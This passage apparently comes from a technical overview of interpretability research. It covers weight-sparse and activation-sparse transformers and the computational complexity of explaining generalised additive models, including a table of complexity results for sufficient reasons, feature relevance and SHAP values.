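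In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete one weight at a time, without choosing a task, and see where the model's predictions change. They then ask a language model to write a short rule for when that weight matters. The rule passes if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text.

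By the strictest measure, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had such a rule. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as that one, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model still have no short description of this kind.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce accuracy less than removing weights does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at any moment. To test whether people could understand the neurons, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6%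 of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match that dense model. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, within the range they tested, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide for the same performance. This suggests that limiting active neurons requires much less extra width than removing weights, but the evidence comes from very small models that write simple stories.

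### Readable models that are still hard to explain

Explanations can be hard to compute even for a readable type of model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies generalised additive models, which have one component per feature. The components are smooth curves, small neural networks or sets of boosted trees. People can plot each component, but how hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the type of component and on which values the features can take.

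| Values each feature can take | Components | Find a smallest sufficient reason | Does a feature ever affect the decision? | SHAP values for the score | SHAP values for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed values | Any | P | coNP-complete | P | #P-complete |
| Whole numbers in a wide range | Smooth curves | P | coNP-complete | P | #P-complete |
| Whole numbers in a wide range | Networks or boosted trees | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
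| Any number in a range | Smooth curves | P | P | P | #P-complete |
| Any number in a range | Networks or boosted trees | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding a smallest sufficient reason requires the highest and lowest values of each component. If a feature has ten possible values, we can try them all, and for a smooth curve we can calculate the extremes. The extremes of a neural network are harder to find, even when it has only one input. The network can extract the binary digits of that input and treat each as a separate yes/no feature, so it can represent a logical formula with many variables.

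Checking whether a feature can ever change a decision is easier when the model uses smooth curves and features can take any value in a range. Unless the model gives everyone the same decision, any feature whose curve is not flat can move some applicant across the threshold. When features take only discrete values, the possible totals may have gaps between them, and checking whether a small change can cross the threshold becomes a subset-sum problem.

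The last two columns differ because the score is a simple sum, so a feature's SHAP value for the score is its component's value for this applicant minus that component's average. For the yes/no decision, we have to find how often the total crosses the threshold, which is a counting problem.

Additive models are easier to explain than ordinary networks in some respects. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for an ordinary network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whatever values the features can take. For an additive model made of networks, the problem is coNP-complete, or in P if each feature has only a few values. The remaining difficulty may be modest in practice, since a verifier only has to check one small network at a time.

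Bassan and colleagues suggest two ways to make the hard cases manageable. One is to sort each feature's values into brackets, so that it has only a few possible values. The other is to round the weights as well, which makes it practical to calculate SHAP values for the decision. Both changes alter the model and can make it less accurate. With income brackets of £10,000, for example, applicants earning £20,000 and £29,999 get the same score for income, while an applicant earning £30,000 gets a different one.
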